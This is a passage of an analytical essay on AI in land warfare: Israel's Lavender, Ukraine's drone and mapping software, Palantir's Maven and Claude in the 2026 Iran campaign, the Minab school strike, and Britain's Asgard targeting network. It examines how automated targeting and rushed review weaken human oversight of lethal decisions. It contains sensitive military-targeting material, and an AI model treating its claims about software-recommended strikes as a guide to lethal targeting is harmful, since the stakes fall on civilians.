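The army rejects much of this. It told the Guardian that it uses no AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone is a militant, and that the system in question is a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people the army may attack. It also said that its analysts must verify each target independently. Kahn and colleagues doubt the reports of such short reviews. Nobody outside the army can inspect the software, so the dispute about what Lavender is remains open. The army's rule and the reports of short reviews could both be true, because some officers may spend only 20 seconds on the required verification.

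Even if the officers' figures are right, an error rate of 10 per cent is easy to misread. Suppose a territory has a million adults, of whom 30,000 are fighters, and a program marks 90 per cent of the fighters and 1 per cent of everybody else. Its list contains 27,000 fighters and 9,700 other people, so 26 per cent of the names are wrong even though the program correctly leaves out 99 per cent of civilians. To get the share of wrong names down to 10 per cent, it could mark only about 0.3 per cent of civilians. Lowering the score needed to put somebody on the list would usually add names that are wrong more often, so one early sample is of little use for judging the error rate in the rest of the war.

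Even with 37,000 names on the list, reviewers could have spent more than 20 seconds on each. Twenty people working 12 hours a day could have given every name ten minutes in about 26 days. Some targets would have moved in that time, and commanders may have thought the delay too dangerous for their own troops. But it was the commanders who judged how much time each person's life warranted.

### Software and drones in Ukraine

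Ukraine provides better evidence about land combat, because its army uses such software along a front that infantry hold. Its shared digital map, Delta, speeds up communication by collecting reports from drones, satellites, sensors and soldiers. When a drone crew finds a Russian gun, it marks the position, and an officer decides whether to attack and with what. Artillery crews can then use Kropyva, a tablet app, to calculate their aim more quickly before they fire, while the drone crew watches where the shells land.

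Software also helps with the search for targets. Ukraine's defence ministry says its Avengers program spots about 12,000 pieces of Russian equipment a week in video. Many of these must be repeated sightings of the same vehicles, so the figure is a better measure of how much video the program processes than of how much equipment it finds.

Attack drones often lose their radio link just before they arrive, because of jamming or because the ground blocks the signal. Terminal guidance lets a drone continue its attack without the link. The pilot locks on to a vehicle in the video, and a small computer aboard the drone follows that patch of the picture from frame to frame and steers towards it. Kateryna Bondar (2025), in *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, reports that autonomous navigation raises the success rate from between 10 and 20 per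 cent to between 70 and 80. At 15 per cent, an army needs nearly seven drones per hit on average, and at 75 per cent about 1.3. These are broad estimates covering many kinds of drone. The drone maker Ihor Matviyuk's lower figure, less than half, was for camouflaged targets, and picking out a hidden vehicle is harder than following one the pilot has already found.

Matviyuk also told Military Times that the operator always commands the final strike, to protect civilians, and every other Ukrainian drone company the newspaper spoke to said the same. With terminal guidance, that command may come several seconds before impact. If a civilian car pulls up beside the targeted truck after the link has failed, nobody can call the drone off. The operator still delegates much less than when releasing a weapon to search a whole valley for anything that looks like a truck.

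The war in Ukraine has also produced the kind of record that earlier combat models lacked. Reuters reported in *Ukraine collects vast war data trove to train AI models* (2024) that OCHI, a system that gathers video from more than 15,000 drone crews, had collected two million hours of footage. But the footage shows only what the drones saw, so a platoon that hid successfully leaves little trace in it. A program trained on it may therefore learn more about soldiers who made mistakes than about those who stayed hidden.

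Ukraine has given its drone units something close to an objective function. Units submit video of their hits and earn points, which they spend on drones and other equipment. The Guardian reported in *Ukrainian computer game-style drone attack system goes 'viral'* (2025) that the government had doubled the reward for killing an infantryman from 6 points to 12. Such a change can redirect a unit's attacks even if its drones stay the same, just as a new value for the bridge redirected the battery's two guns. It can also distort the unit's choice of targets, since a crew short of drones may attack a high-scoring vehicle and ignore a machine gun holding up the neighbouring battalion.

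Machines have also begun to take ground. In December 2024, Ukraine's Khartiia brigade attacked Russian positions near Lyptsi with ground robots and drones and no infantry, and the country's Third Army Corps later said that an armed robot had held a position for 45 days. People controlled these machines remotely, so the operations suggest that an army can move some of its soldiers away from the front line, but they are not evidence that a program can decide which positions are worth holding.

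### The Maven Smart System

The American air and missile campaign against Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, relied on the Maven Smart System, a platform the software company Palantir built under a $1.3 billion contract. The table combines descriptions from Military Times, Albergotti's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (2026), and The New Indian Express, which retells several American reports.

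| Step | What Maven does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a target | Puts satellite images, drone video, radar and signals intelligence on one screen and suggests targets | Analysts keep the intelligence databases up to date |
| Identifying it | Classifies the target | Imagery specialists and targeting staff check the classification |
| Deciding to strike | Ranks targets and recommends weapons | Lawyers review the target and a commander approves it |
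| Preparing the attack | Assembles a strike plan, including fuel and munitions | Staff adjust the plan by clicking and dragging |

Maven condenses hours or days of this work into minutes. Anthropic's Claude was part of the system during the campaign, although the day before the campaign began, the administration had ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's products. Accounts of what Claude did differ. Albergotti writes that it scans and summarises documents, and that language models are far from able to make targeting decisions. According to Military Times, it semi-autonomously ranks targets by strategic importance and drafts a legal justification for each strike. The second role would give the model much more influence, because a commander short of time may never reach the targets at the bottom of the list, and having a justification already written makes a strike easier to approve.

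American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Lacey's figure of over 13,000 strikes in 38 days averages about 340 a day, so the first day was roughly three times as intense. It is uncertain how much of this was due to software. Military Times cites a Washington Post report that Maven generated hundreds of coordinates on the first day. But in TimesLIVE's *Bombed Iranian girls school had vivid website and years long online presence* (2026), a Reuters investigation, the retired Marine officer Mark Cancian explains that Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, would also have had a longstanding list of targets in case of war.

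The distinction matters because AI mostly helps the American military find unknown or moving targets, according to Albergotti. People had put fixed sites such as naval bases on the target list years earlier. In Pentagon data published in 2024, Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts, and its accuracy fell below 30 per cent in bad weather. Those figures are old for such software. They also measure how well it recognises objects in images, whereas the worst known error of the campaign began with a database entry.

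### The strike on the school in Minab

At about 10:45 on the first morning of the war, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran. The school stood next to a naval compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a branch of the Iranian military. Satellite pictures from 2013 show the two sharing one compound. By 2016 a fence separated them and the school had its own entrance, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*. Reuters found that satellite images showed painted walls by 2018 and playground markings later. The school also had a website with dozens of photographs of its pupils and appeared in a local business listing.

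The American record still described the site as military. An intelligence analyst had noticed the changes and noted them in a digital tool in 2019, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. analyst’s missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026). The tool had no link to the official database the military uses to develop targets, so the remark never reached a commander. Analysts reviewed the building several more times over the following years, but nobody updated the database. The Decoder reports that the Defense Intelligence Agency, which runs the database, was also late in moving to the new one.

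The short timetable then made the mistake harder to catch. The administration wanted an overwhelming first assault, and diplomatic talks collapsed shortly before it. Staff had only days to assess and approve more than 1,000 potential targets, according to The New Indian Express, which draws on Bloomberg's account of the Pentagon's unpublished inquiry. CNN's sources said analysts could not update all the old information in time.

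Reviewers normally recheck each target in the last day or two before a strike. If they notice an anomaly, they can have software compare old and new satellite pictures pixel by pixel. Former officials told Albergotti it was unclear whether anybody had requested this comparison at Minab, and a reviewer who saw no older picture would have had little reason to request it. Intelligence staff, imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders all handled the target, and the inquiry reportedly found high confidence in its military label at every stage. Their agreement provided little independent confirmation, as when a second reviewer checks a target against the same database as the first.

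A separate team was supposed to look for risks to civilians and might have brought in new information. Hegseth had cut Central Command's team from ten people to one, according to Military Times, and Bloomberg's sources said nobody on it reviewed the site.

Counts of the dead differ. The Iranian Red Crescent counted 175. Iranian state media reported 168 children and 14 adults killed, according to KEYT, while UN and Iranian officials cited by Military Times said at least 168 people were killed in total, so some reports may have confused the number of children with the total. Local authorities later reported at least 156 deaths, including 120 children. Airwars (2026), a group that documents civilian deaths, identified victims by name and reconstructed family trees to match children with parents who also died. It recorded at least 157 dead and 95 wounded. Its death count is probably the safest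 minimum, and a count by name may miss people whose families nobody could reach.

### People, software and the missing check

By March a preliminary American assessment had found the United States at fault, according to OPB's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026). Many critics blamed AI, but Albergotti's sources, who were former military officials and people familiar with the campaign, blamed the humans who had gathered the intelligence and maintained the list. Crootof's *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (2026) compares the strike to two earlier errors the American military made in Afghanistan without a language model. One killed at least 42 people at a medical facility in 2015, and the other killed ten civilians in 2021.

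Albergotti goes further and suggests that AI would probably not have made this mistake, since an internet search or a closer look at satellite images could have revealed the school. That is plausible if someone had instructed the program to check. But the software in use that day had access to plenty of information and did not prevent the strike, so the argument supports a different use of AI and does little to defend the military's.

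In September, Bloomberg published a fuller account of the inquiry, based on officials involved in it. It found that people had failed, partly in how they relied on the software. Some Central Command staff had expected Maven to flag dated or inconsistent intelligence, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. Palantir replied that others were responsible for the data and for spotting faults in them, and that nothing shows its software caused the error. Both accounts may be true, in which case nobody was checking the intelligence for these faults, because officers seem to have believed the software was doing it.

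It is less clear whether Maven also proposed the school. Bloomberg's sources said the system had recommended the site for the first day, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Pentagon officials insist that Maven does not select targets independently. A program can recommend sites, in one sense, by moving them to the top of an old list without having found them itself. None of the reports claims that software ordered the attack.

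The inquiry could settle some of this. Central Command received the report in April, but the Pentagon had not published it by late October.

In May, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of the command, said the investigation was "coming to an end" (Bloomberg Government, *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says*, 2026). An official told KEYT that the investigation was later delayed by failures that went back years and needed more examination. Bloomberg's sources said in October that senior officials planned to withhold the findings until after the midterm elections.

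In September, the UN's fact-finding mission on Iran found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. KBC's *UN experts say grounds to believe US committed war crimes* reports that the mission considered the school the intended point of impact, partly because survivors said missiles had struck it twice. That finding rules out a stray missile aimed at the base next door. The mission also thought the failure to update the intelligence and confirm the building's use went beyond negligence. It described the United States as "acting recklessly", according to Ynetnews' *UN says US strikes in Iran were war crimes* (2026).

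"Reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than a criminal court would apply. The mission could not enter Iran, and it relied partly on press reports of the American inquiry and on the United States being the only party to the war that has Tomahawk missiles. A State Department official said that his government gave the findings no credibility. The finding of recklessness concerns the decision to strike without adequate checks, so it would not depend on whether a person or a program first put the school on the target list.

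Central Command responded to the strike by adding more AI. It worked with Palantir and the Pentagon's Maven office on dozens of changes to Maven, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), which summarises Bloomberg's reporting. The software can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is civilian. Staff also use more public information and refresh planned targets before a strike. Maven still cannot correct the official database itself.

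Such a check could help a lot even if it is far from perfect. Suppose 20 of 1,000 listed targets have become civilian sites, and a program flags 18 of them along with 49 of the 980 genuine targets. Analysts then have 67 sites to investigate and can spend about 15 times as long on each as they could if they examined the whole list. The program still misses two civilian sites, and reviewers may be more confident than before that those two are genuine targets because it did not flag them. An enemy who learned how the check worked could also disguise a barracks as a civilian site, for example by painting a playground on its roof.

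### What the wars say about computing land combat

Minab almost exactly fits Barrett-Taylor and Wilde's warning about fighting a digital picture of the enemy. The planning was efficient and the missiles were accurate, but the picture was at least ten years old. Minab is weaker support for the claim that war cannot be calculated, because the missing fact was a wall that a satellite could photograph and an analyst had already recorded. Clausewitz would have recognised the lost note as friction, but connecting two databases might have prevented it.

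Goldfarb and Lindsay's division of labour between prediction and judgement also looks different in each place. At Minab the staff failed at prediction in Goldfarb and Lindsay's sense, because they filled in missing information about the building wrongly. They didn't need better judgement to know that a school full of children was not a lawful target. In Gaza, if the officers' account is right, the most important choices were judgements about how high a score made somebody a target and how many civilians the army would kill to reach him. Commanders made those choices once, for thousands of cases, as the theory predicts.

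Humans approved the strike on the school, so people who want humans to keep lethal decisions cannot claim that human approval would have prevented it. They can still point to the danger of reviewing strikes without time or independent information, and their argument about responsibility is harder to dismiss. The mission called for full compensation for the victims, according to Global Issues' *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians* (2026), and President Trump said in June that it might never be possible to determine who was at fault. An army that names no one responsible when people made every formal decision is unlikely to find it easier when a machine has made some of them.

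Advocates of machine command draw their best evidence from strikes, namely the speed of the Iranian campaign and Ukraine's guided drones. A building on a target list has fixed coordinates and can be matched with a weapon weeks in advance, so planning 1,000 attacks on such buildings is close to the weapon-target assignment problem. A company that has to take a village faces fighters who move between houses, and it must have the food and ammunition to hold the village when they return the next morning. Ukraine's software helps such a company see and shoot, but officers still decide whether to attack the village and what to do if the neighbouring company fails.

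The number of targets struck is also a poor guide to who is winning. The Israeli army said it had hit 15,000 targets in Gaza in the first 35 days. A year into the war, its ground troops went back into Jabalia for a third major operation, and in January 2025 the American secretary of state, Antony Blinken, said Hamas had recruited almost as many fighters as it had lost. In Iran, 13,000 strikes in 38 days did not bring a settled peace. In a speech on 21 September, nearly seven months after the first missiles, the chair of the UN mission, Sara Hossain, still described the American and Israeli campaign as ongoing (UN Geneva, *HRC 63- Human Rights in Iran*, 2026). She added that Iran's government was using the hostilities as a pretext to intensify its persecution of protesters, which a count of destroyed targets would not show.

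## Whether speed forces delegation, and how this changes the character of war

The opening day of the Iran campaign showed how quickly an army can attack a long list of fixed targets. Advocates of machine command draw a general rule from such speed: the faster side wins, so an army that waits for human approval will lose. The argument needs four premises:

1. The side that observes, decides and acts first gains enough of an advantage to win battles.
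2. Deciding is the slow part, not moving troops or bringing up fuel.
3. Armies can't decide much faster while people still approve the decisions.
4. Enemies will stop asking for approval, and the mistakes that follow will cost them less than the saved time is worth.

General Dan Caine, chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, argued for the first premise in September 2026. MeriTalk quotes him as saying that the side that can see, understand, decide and act first will have the advantage in a future fight. He mentioned AI-enabled vessels that helped rescue the crew of an army helicopter that crashed near Oman, and Ukrainian drones that keep flying towards a target after losing their radio link. Both show AI helping forces to see and act, but neither shows a side winning because it decided sooner, since the rescuers had to find two people in a large sea and the drones finish attacks that their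 pilots have begun.

The idea is also older than current AI. In *Obstructive Warfare* (2024), a paper for the Canadian think tank CIGI, retired US Army officer Amos Fox points out that the army based its 2001 concept for future forces on seeing, understanding and acting first, then finishing decisively. American forces usually did see and act first in Iraq and Afghanistan, but both wars became long insurgencies.

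### How long a commander has

Whether a machine has to decide depends on how long the opportunity lasts and how much of that time the rest of the work takes. The figures in the table are invented.

| Task | Opportunity lasts | Everything except deciding takes | Time left to decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shoot down a missile aimed at a headquarters | 30 seconds | 20 seconds | 10 seconds |
| Shell an enemy gun before it moves | 12 minutes | 5 minutes | 7 minutes |
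| Attack a village before enemy reserves arrive | 30 hours | 18 hours | 12 hours |

An officer with ten seconds to act can do little more than press a button, so the argument holds for the missile. It also holds for a large drone swarm, because 200 drones arriving over ten minutes leave three seconds for each. A person can still decide beforehand when to switch the defences on and what area they may cover. Mistakes also tend to do less harm here, because a missile or drone has nobody on board, although the system may misidentify its target, as happened in the Patriot accidents of 2003.

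An officer can approve fire on the gun within seven minutes if the report arrives at once, but not if the report takes ten minutes to pass between desks. In that case, the army needs faster messages, and an officer can still approve fire.

The timing of the village attack depends mostly on trucks and tanks. If the staff take six hours to plan it, the attack begins after 24 hours. Software that wrote the plan in a minute would reduce this to about 18 hours and give the companies more time to prepare. If the commander then questioned the plan for an hour, the attack would begin after about 19 hours. If the fuel can't arrive before morning, the attack will have to wait for it even if the plan is finished earlier.

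Watling (2023) makes a similar distinction in *Supporting Command and Control for Land Forces on a Data-Rich Battlefield*. He thinks delays in controlling weapons must be as short as possible, but delays in commanding the force can be long if the commander's picture is as complete as the staff can reasonably make it. Controlling weapons is a growing part of land combat, because drones watch the front constantly and can attack whatever they find. But an army can automate its response to drones without automating the decision to attack the village.

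British plans for Estonia show how much of an army's speed depends on supplies. According to the UK government's *European security strengthened under landmark UK and Estonia agreement*, Britain will begin storing equipment and ammunition there in 2026 for the brigade that would reinforce the country. Estonia's defence minister expects this to help the brigade respond significantly faster in a crisis. The time saved would come from storing supplies in advance, without any headquarters having to delegate decisions.

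### What Project Asgard sped up

The British Army's Project Asgard, a network of sensors, software and weapons for finding and striking targets, is a useful test of the third premise. The 4th Light Brigade tried it in Estonia in May 2025. In the UK government's *Fundamental lethality shift for British Army spearheaded by novel targeting tech 'ASGARD'*, the head of the army, General Sir Roly Walker, says of the time needed to see, decide and strike, "What took hours, now takes minutes."

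Calibre Defence's *Project ASGARD; the British Army's path to doubling lethality* (2025) describes the process that used to take hours. When soldiers see a target they can't shoot themselves, they report it up the chain of command. At headquarters, staff work out which weapons can reach it and how much collateral damage a strike would do. A lawyer advises whether the strike is legal, and others make sure no friendly aircraft are in the way. Officers call this "swivel chairing", because they keep turning their chairs to tell each other what is on their screens.

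With Asgard, software identifies a target in a drone's video and sends its position, in a format other programs can read, to the commander's display. Another program handles the legal review, the damage estimate and the choice of weapon, and the order then goes to the artillery or an attack drone. Asgard therefore seems to save time mostly by moving data and preparing paperwork, while the commander still decides what to strike. This counts against the third premise, because the brigade apparently became much faster without removing human approval. However, Calibre Defence does not say how much of the legal review the program does alone. If a lawyer only glances at the result, the army has delegated more than the diagram shows.

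A later test in Norway also moved data faster. An air vice-marshal told Janes that the network could send a strike's damage assessment to a commando in a trench and to headquarters in Britain "in milliseconds". Somebody still had to read the assessment and decide whether to fire again.

Walker (2025), in *RUSI Land Warfare Conference 2025*, reports that in an experiment called Project Convergence, new software cut the time a larger headquarters, a corps, needed to engage one target from 16 minutes to four. The corps also destroyed ten times as many targets in a day. If the staff dealt with one target at a time, the shorter engagements can't explain the whole increase. At four minutes or more per target, a tenfold increase means that each target previously took at least 40 minutes, including at least 24 minutes between engagements. Most of the gain would then have come from cutting that gap.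 Walker credits the software with reducing the mental load on the staff between missions. He also says that a new training programme cut the time from detection to firing by a third in other units, so software is not the only way to get faster.

There is little independent evidence for these claims. Major General Indrek Sirel, who commands the Estonian division, said that parts of Asgard had already improved the brigade's performance, but he said so in a video for the project's showcase. Breaking Defense's *UK's Project ASGARD plots next steps following live trials in Estonia* (2025) reports that the network connected 850 soldiers by smartphone but that the trial used few sensors and weapons. None of these accounts of the trial reports how often the system misidentified a target. Calibre Defence found it unclear how Asgard would work if Russia jammed its radio links. In November 2026 ARX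 Robotics announced another tenfold speed-up after a ground robot that it sells sent targets to Asgard in Kenya, according to *ARX robot first to plug into British Army's ASGARD network* (West, 2026).

Independent evidence may be slow to arrive. Asgard is the army's part of a "digital targeting web" intended to link sensors and weapons across all the British forces. In June 2026 the government allocated a further £1.8 billion to the web, according to Rozouvan (2026), in *UK DIP 2026*. But RUSI's *Making Sense of Britain's Digital Targeting Web* had warned in 2025 that the web had no defined end state or measurable outcomes, which makes progress hard to judge, and expected the real test to be Steadfast Defender, a large NATO exercise in 2027. The exercise should measure the brigade's own casualties as well as time. The army says Asgard helps to double its lethality, but by Reynolds and Watling's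 definition lethality also depends on those casualties, which firing sooner may or may not reduce.

### What happens when targeting outruns the ammunition

Suppose a corps has 1,800 rockets and uses three on each target. The rockets last 30 days if it strikes 20 targets a day, but only three days if it strikes 200. If the enemy is still fighting on the fourth day, the faster corps is worse off unless it chose its targets well or needed the speed to stop an attack that would have been over by then. Fox gives the example of the battle to retake Mosul from Islamic State, during which American forces nearly ran out of precision munitions several times.

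Tollast, Sylvia and Savill (2026), in *Modern Targeting in European Militaries*, fear that if a British force fought a Russian army in Europe, fast, decentralised targeting could wear the enemy down without defeating it. For example, a brigade can find Russian drone crews by their radio signals and attack them one by one. Some evidence from Ukraine suggests that this takes surveillance away from more valuable targets, such as supply depots. Destroying a bridge might also keep many drone crews out of range at once. Someone has to choose between attacking the crews and attacking the bridge, and that choice matters more the faster the force uses up its rockets.

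Tollast and colleagues also criticise a principle from the team building the British web, that "assurance, legalities, ethics and security must accelerate tempo, not constrain it". They argue that safeguards add steps and can no more speed up targeting than friction can speed up a moving object. That is slightly too strong, because a lawyer can mark the hospitals on a map in advance, so that checking a target takes a second instead of an hour. But the check then depends on the map being accurate, and at Minab the record was at least ten years old. Companies that sell military software, including one of Asgard's suppliers, helped to fund the study, which makes its scepticism about speed more credible.

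### Will fighting become more static?

Peter Layton expects AI to push armies towards positional war, in which each side holds strong ground and tries to destroy the other's troops and equipment faster than they can be replaced. In RUSI's *Human-Machine Teaming's Shared Cognition Changes How War is Made*, he argues that software can assess losses because they can be counted. Manoeuvre aims to surprise and paralyse the enemy commander, which is much harder to measure. Teams of people and machines will therefore drift towards attrition without noticing, and if both sides have such teams, the front may stop moving.

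An invented example shows how this could happen. If a brigade holds a ridge, the enemy loses 300 soldiers and the brigade loses 100, a net gain of 200. If it marches behind the enemy's lines at night, the enemy loses 100 and the brigade loses 200, a net loss of 100, but another 6,000 enemy soldiers might give up. A program that leaves out this possibility will always choose the ridge. If it includes even a 6 per cent chance of a collapse, the march has an expected net gain of 260 (0.06 × 6,000 − 100) and the program chooses it. The drift that Layton fears is therefore possible, but it isn't inherent in machines. It comes from leaving out a number that is hard to estimate. The program that beat the best players of Generals.io had learned a game in which feints and hidden flanking moves matter.

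Layton has little evidence for his theory. He calls it "conceivable, but unprovable" that Ukraine's Delta system contributed to the shift to positional war in 2023, when its use was spreading. Fox dates a relative stalemate earlier, to the summer of 2022, although Ukraine's rapid advance near Kharkiv that September shows the front could still move. Layton notes that in Gaza, foot soldiers were easier to find than senior commanders and came to dominate the target lists. That fits his theory, but Israeli commanders also chose to attack junior fighters even when doing so killed many civilians.

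Researchers could test the theory directly by giving the same situations to staffs with and without planning software and counting how often each group chose to manoeuvre. If the software made no difference, Layton would be wrong about the cause, even if future fronts were static.

Fox also expects more positional war, but attributes it to soldiers' need for cover rather than to how software works. Soldiers under attack from the air go underground or into towns, as they did in the First World War, before armies planned with computers. Better sensors and faster strikes make open ground deadlier, so troops dig in sooner. An army that wants the ground must still take, clear and hold it. Fox therefore thinks AI will be most useful early in a war, by disrupting the enemy's data and decisions before enemy troops can dig in.

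The evidence for Fox is better. Drones and long-range weapons did great damage to Armenian forces in 2020 and to Russian columns on the roads to Kyiv in 2022, but achieved much less once Russian troops were in trenches. Kherson fits his account less well, because Russia gave up the city in November 2022 after months of rocket strikes on the bridges that supplied it, though Ukrainian ground forces were also advancing. If strikes alone made a dug-in army abandon a province, that would count heavily against him. Fox accepts that a future land force may include robots, so his account would survive if robots took and held ground.

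### Short wars or long ones?

Lacey, by contrast, forecasts decisive campaigns at machine speed, in which one side loses its sensors, aircraft and missiles before it can respond. The 13,000 strikes on Iran are the closest case so far, and Tollast and colleagues do not consider the result a strategic victory. That is only weak evidence against Lacey, whose forecast concerns wars after 2030 with far more capable systems. The forecast would be much harder to defend if two armies with such systems fought each other and were still fighting a year later.

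Goldfarb and Lindsay expect long, indecisive wars, partly because enemies will adapt and partly because of how armies make decisions. If predictions reach more people, more of them have to judge what to do, and more of them can object. For example, if five offices must agree to an operation and each independently approves 90 per cent of proposals, only 59 per cent will go ahead (0.9⁵). Better information may therefore speed up each office but slow down the army as a whole. It also becomes harder to tell who is responsible for a decision when so many people have shared in it.

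NATO members had a dispute like this during the Kosovo war of 1999, when they argued at length over whether to bomb Serbian infrastructure or concentrate on Serbian forces. But that war and the long wars in Vietnam and Afghanistan came before current AI, so it is hard to say how much AI adds. Goldfarb and Lindsay would have to reconsider if two armies that relied heavily on AI fought a short war with a clear result that both governments accepted.

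### Technology firms in the headquarters

Anthony King, a professor of war studies at the University of Exeter, thinks the important change is in who works in a headquarters. He interviewed more than 120 people in the American, British and Israeli armed forces, governments and technology industries for his book *AI, Automation, and War*. King argues that AI helps people plan and find targets faster but does not replace them. To use it, armies bring civilian engineers into operational headquarters to work beside the staff. He calls this partnership a "military-tech complex" and expects it to become as powerful as the military-industrial complex was in the last century.

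The mechanism is plausible because the software constantly needs repairs and new data, and most of the people who can provide them work for companies. Asgard involved about 20 companies, and Walker says firms' staff were embedded in the corps headquarters during Project Convergence. POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, warns that dependence on foreign technology companies can undermine national autonomy. The American government's dispute with Anthropic was also partly about dependence on a technology company. If armies learned to maintain such systems themselves, or could replace a major supplier within weeks without losing much, King's forecast would look exaggerated. Ukraine's Delta, which grew out of work by military volunteers, suggests an army does not have to buy everything from large firms.

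Alnajar, reviewing the book, objects that King's own figures from Gaza show people merely approving an algorithm's selections, with Lavender producing 428 targets a day and officers spending 20 seconds on each. King regards even deferring to a machine as a collective human choice. King is partly right, since the army could have assigned more reviewers, but Alnajar is right that choosing to defer to a machine is different from overseeing it.

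### Does any of this change the nature of war?

Fox, King, and Goldfarb and Lindsay all describe changes in the character of war. Layton goes further, arguing that a war partly planned by machines has a different nature because passion, creativity and political purpose belong to people. But he also says that AI has no will of its own. If so, the political purpose still comes from people, and the violence and chance remain as well. A stronger case would need a machine that chose the war's purpose, and even Lacey leaves the decision to start a war and the commander's intent to people.

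### Smaller headquarters and mission command

Many officers expect headquarters to shrink, mainly for protection. A large command post is easy to find and destroy, so Watling wants to disperse its staff, and small scattered teams need software to do much of their work. This gives commanders a reason to delegate to software even when they have plenty of time. In May 2026 a NATO corps headquarters led by Britain practised this in disused tunnels at Charing Cross station in London. *Underground op at Charing Cross* (2026), in the army's magazine *Soldier*, says the next war will need smaller, dispersed command posts and calls it "a game of speed".

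Radio Royal's *British troops train for war with Russia from the London Underground* reports that just over 100 people took part in the training, but that the headquarters would have about 500 if it deployed. Goldfarb and Lindsay point out that earlier advances in surveillance made headquarters larger, because somebody had to interpret the extra information. A fair count of headquarters staff must include contractors and analysts working from home bases. If a command post went from 500 people to 200 while 400 others supported it from Britain, it would be harder to hit, but the total staff would have grown to 600.

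The same networks could strengthen or weaken mission command. Tollast and colleagues expect armies that carry out hundreds of strikes a day with unreliable radios to pass authority for most strikes down to mid-level or even junior commanders. British ministers and generals, who got used to overseeing individual strikes against terrorists, would have to stop doing so. But a network that carries a lieutenant's drone video to a general also lets the general interfere. Watling warns that this would be disastrous, because senior commanders would be fighting the lieutenant's battle instead of allocating reserves.

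Software could also take over decisions that mission command leaves to junior leaders. Slides from the British web's team include the principle "automation by default, human by exception". Suppose a captain finds an enemy command vehicle and wants to watch it for an hour, because it may lead her to the tanks behind the hill. The network has already matched the vehicle with a gun. If she has to justify holding fire, the general has in effect delegated the decision to the network rather than to her. An exercise could measure this by recording how often junior commanders overrule the network, how often they are right, and whether their superiors let them do it again.
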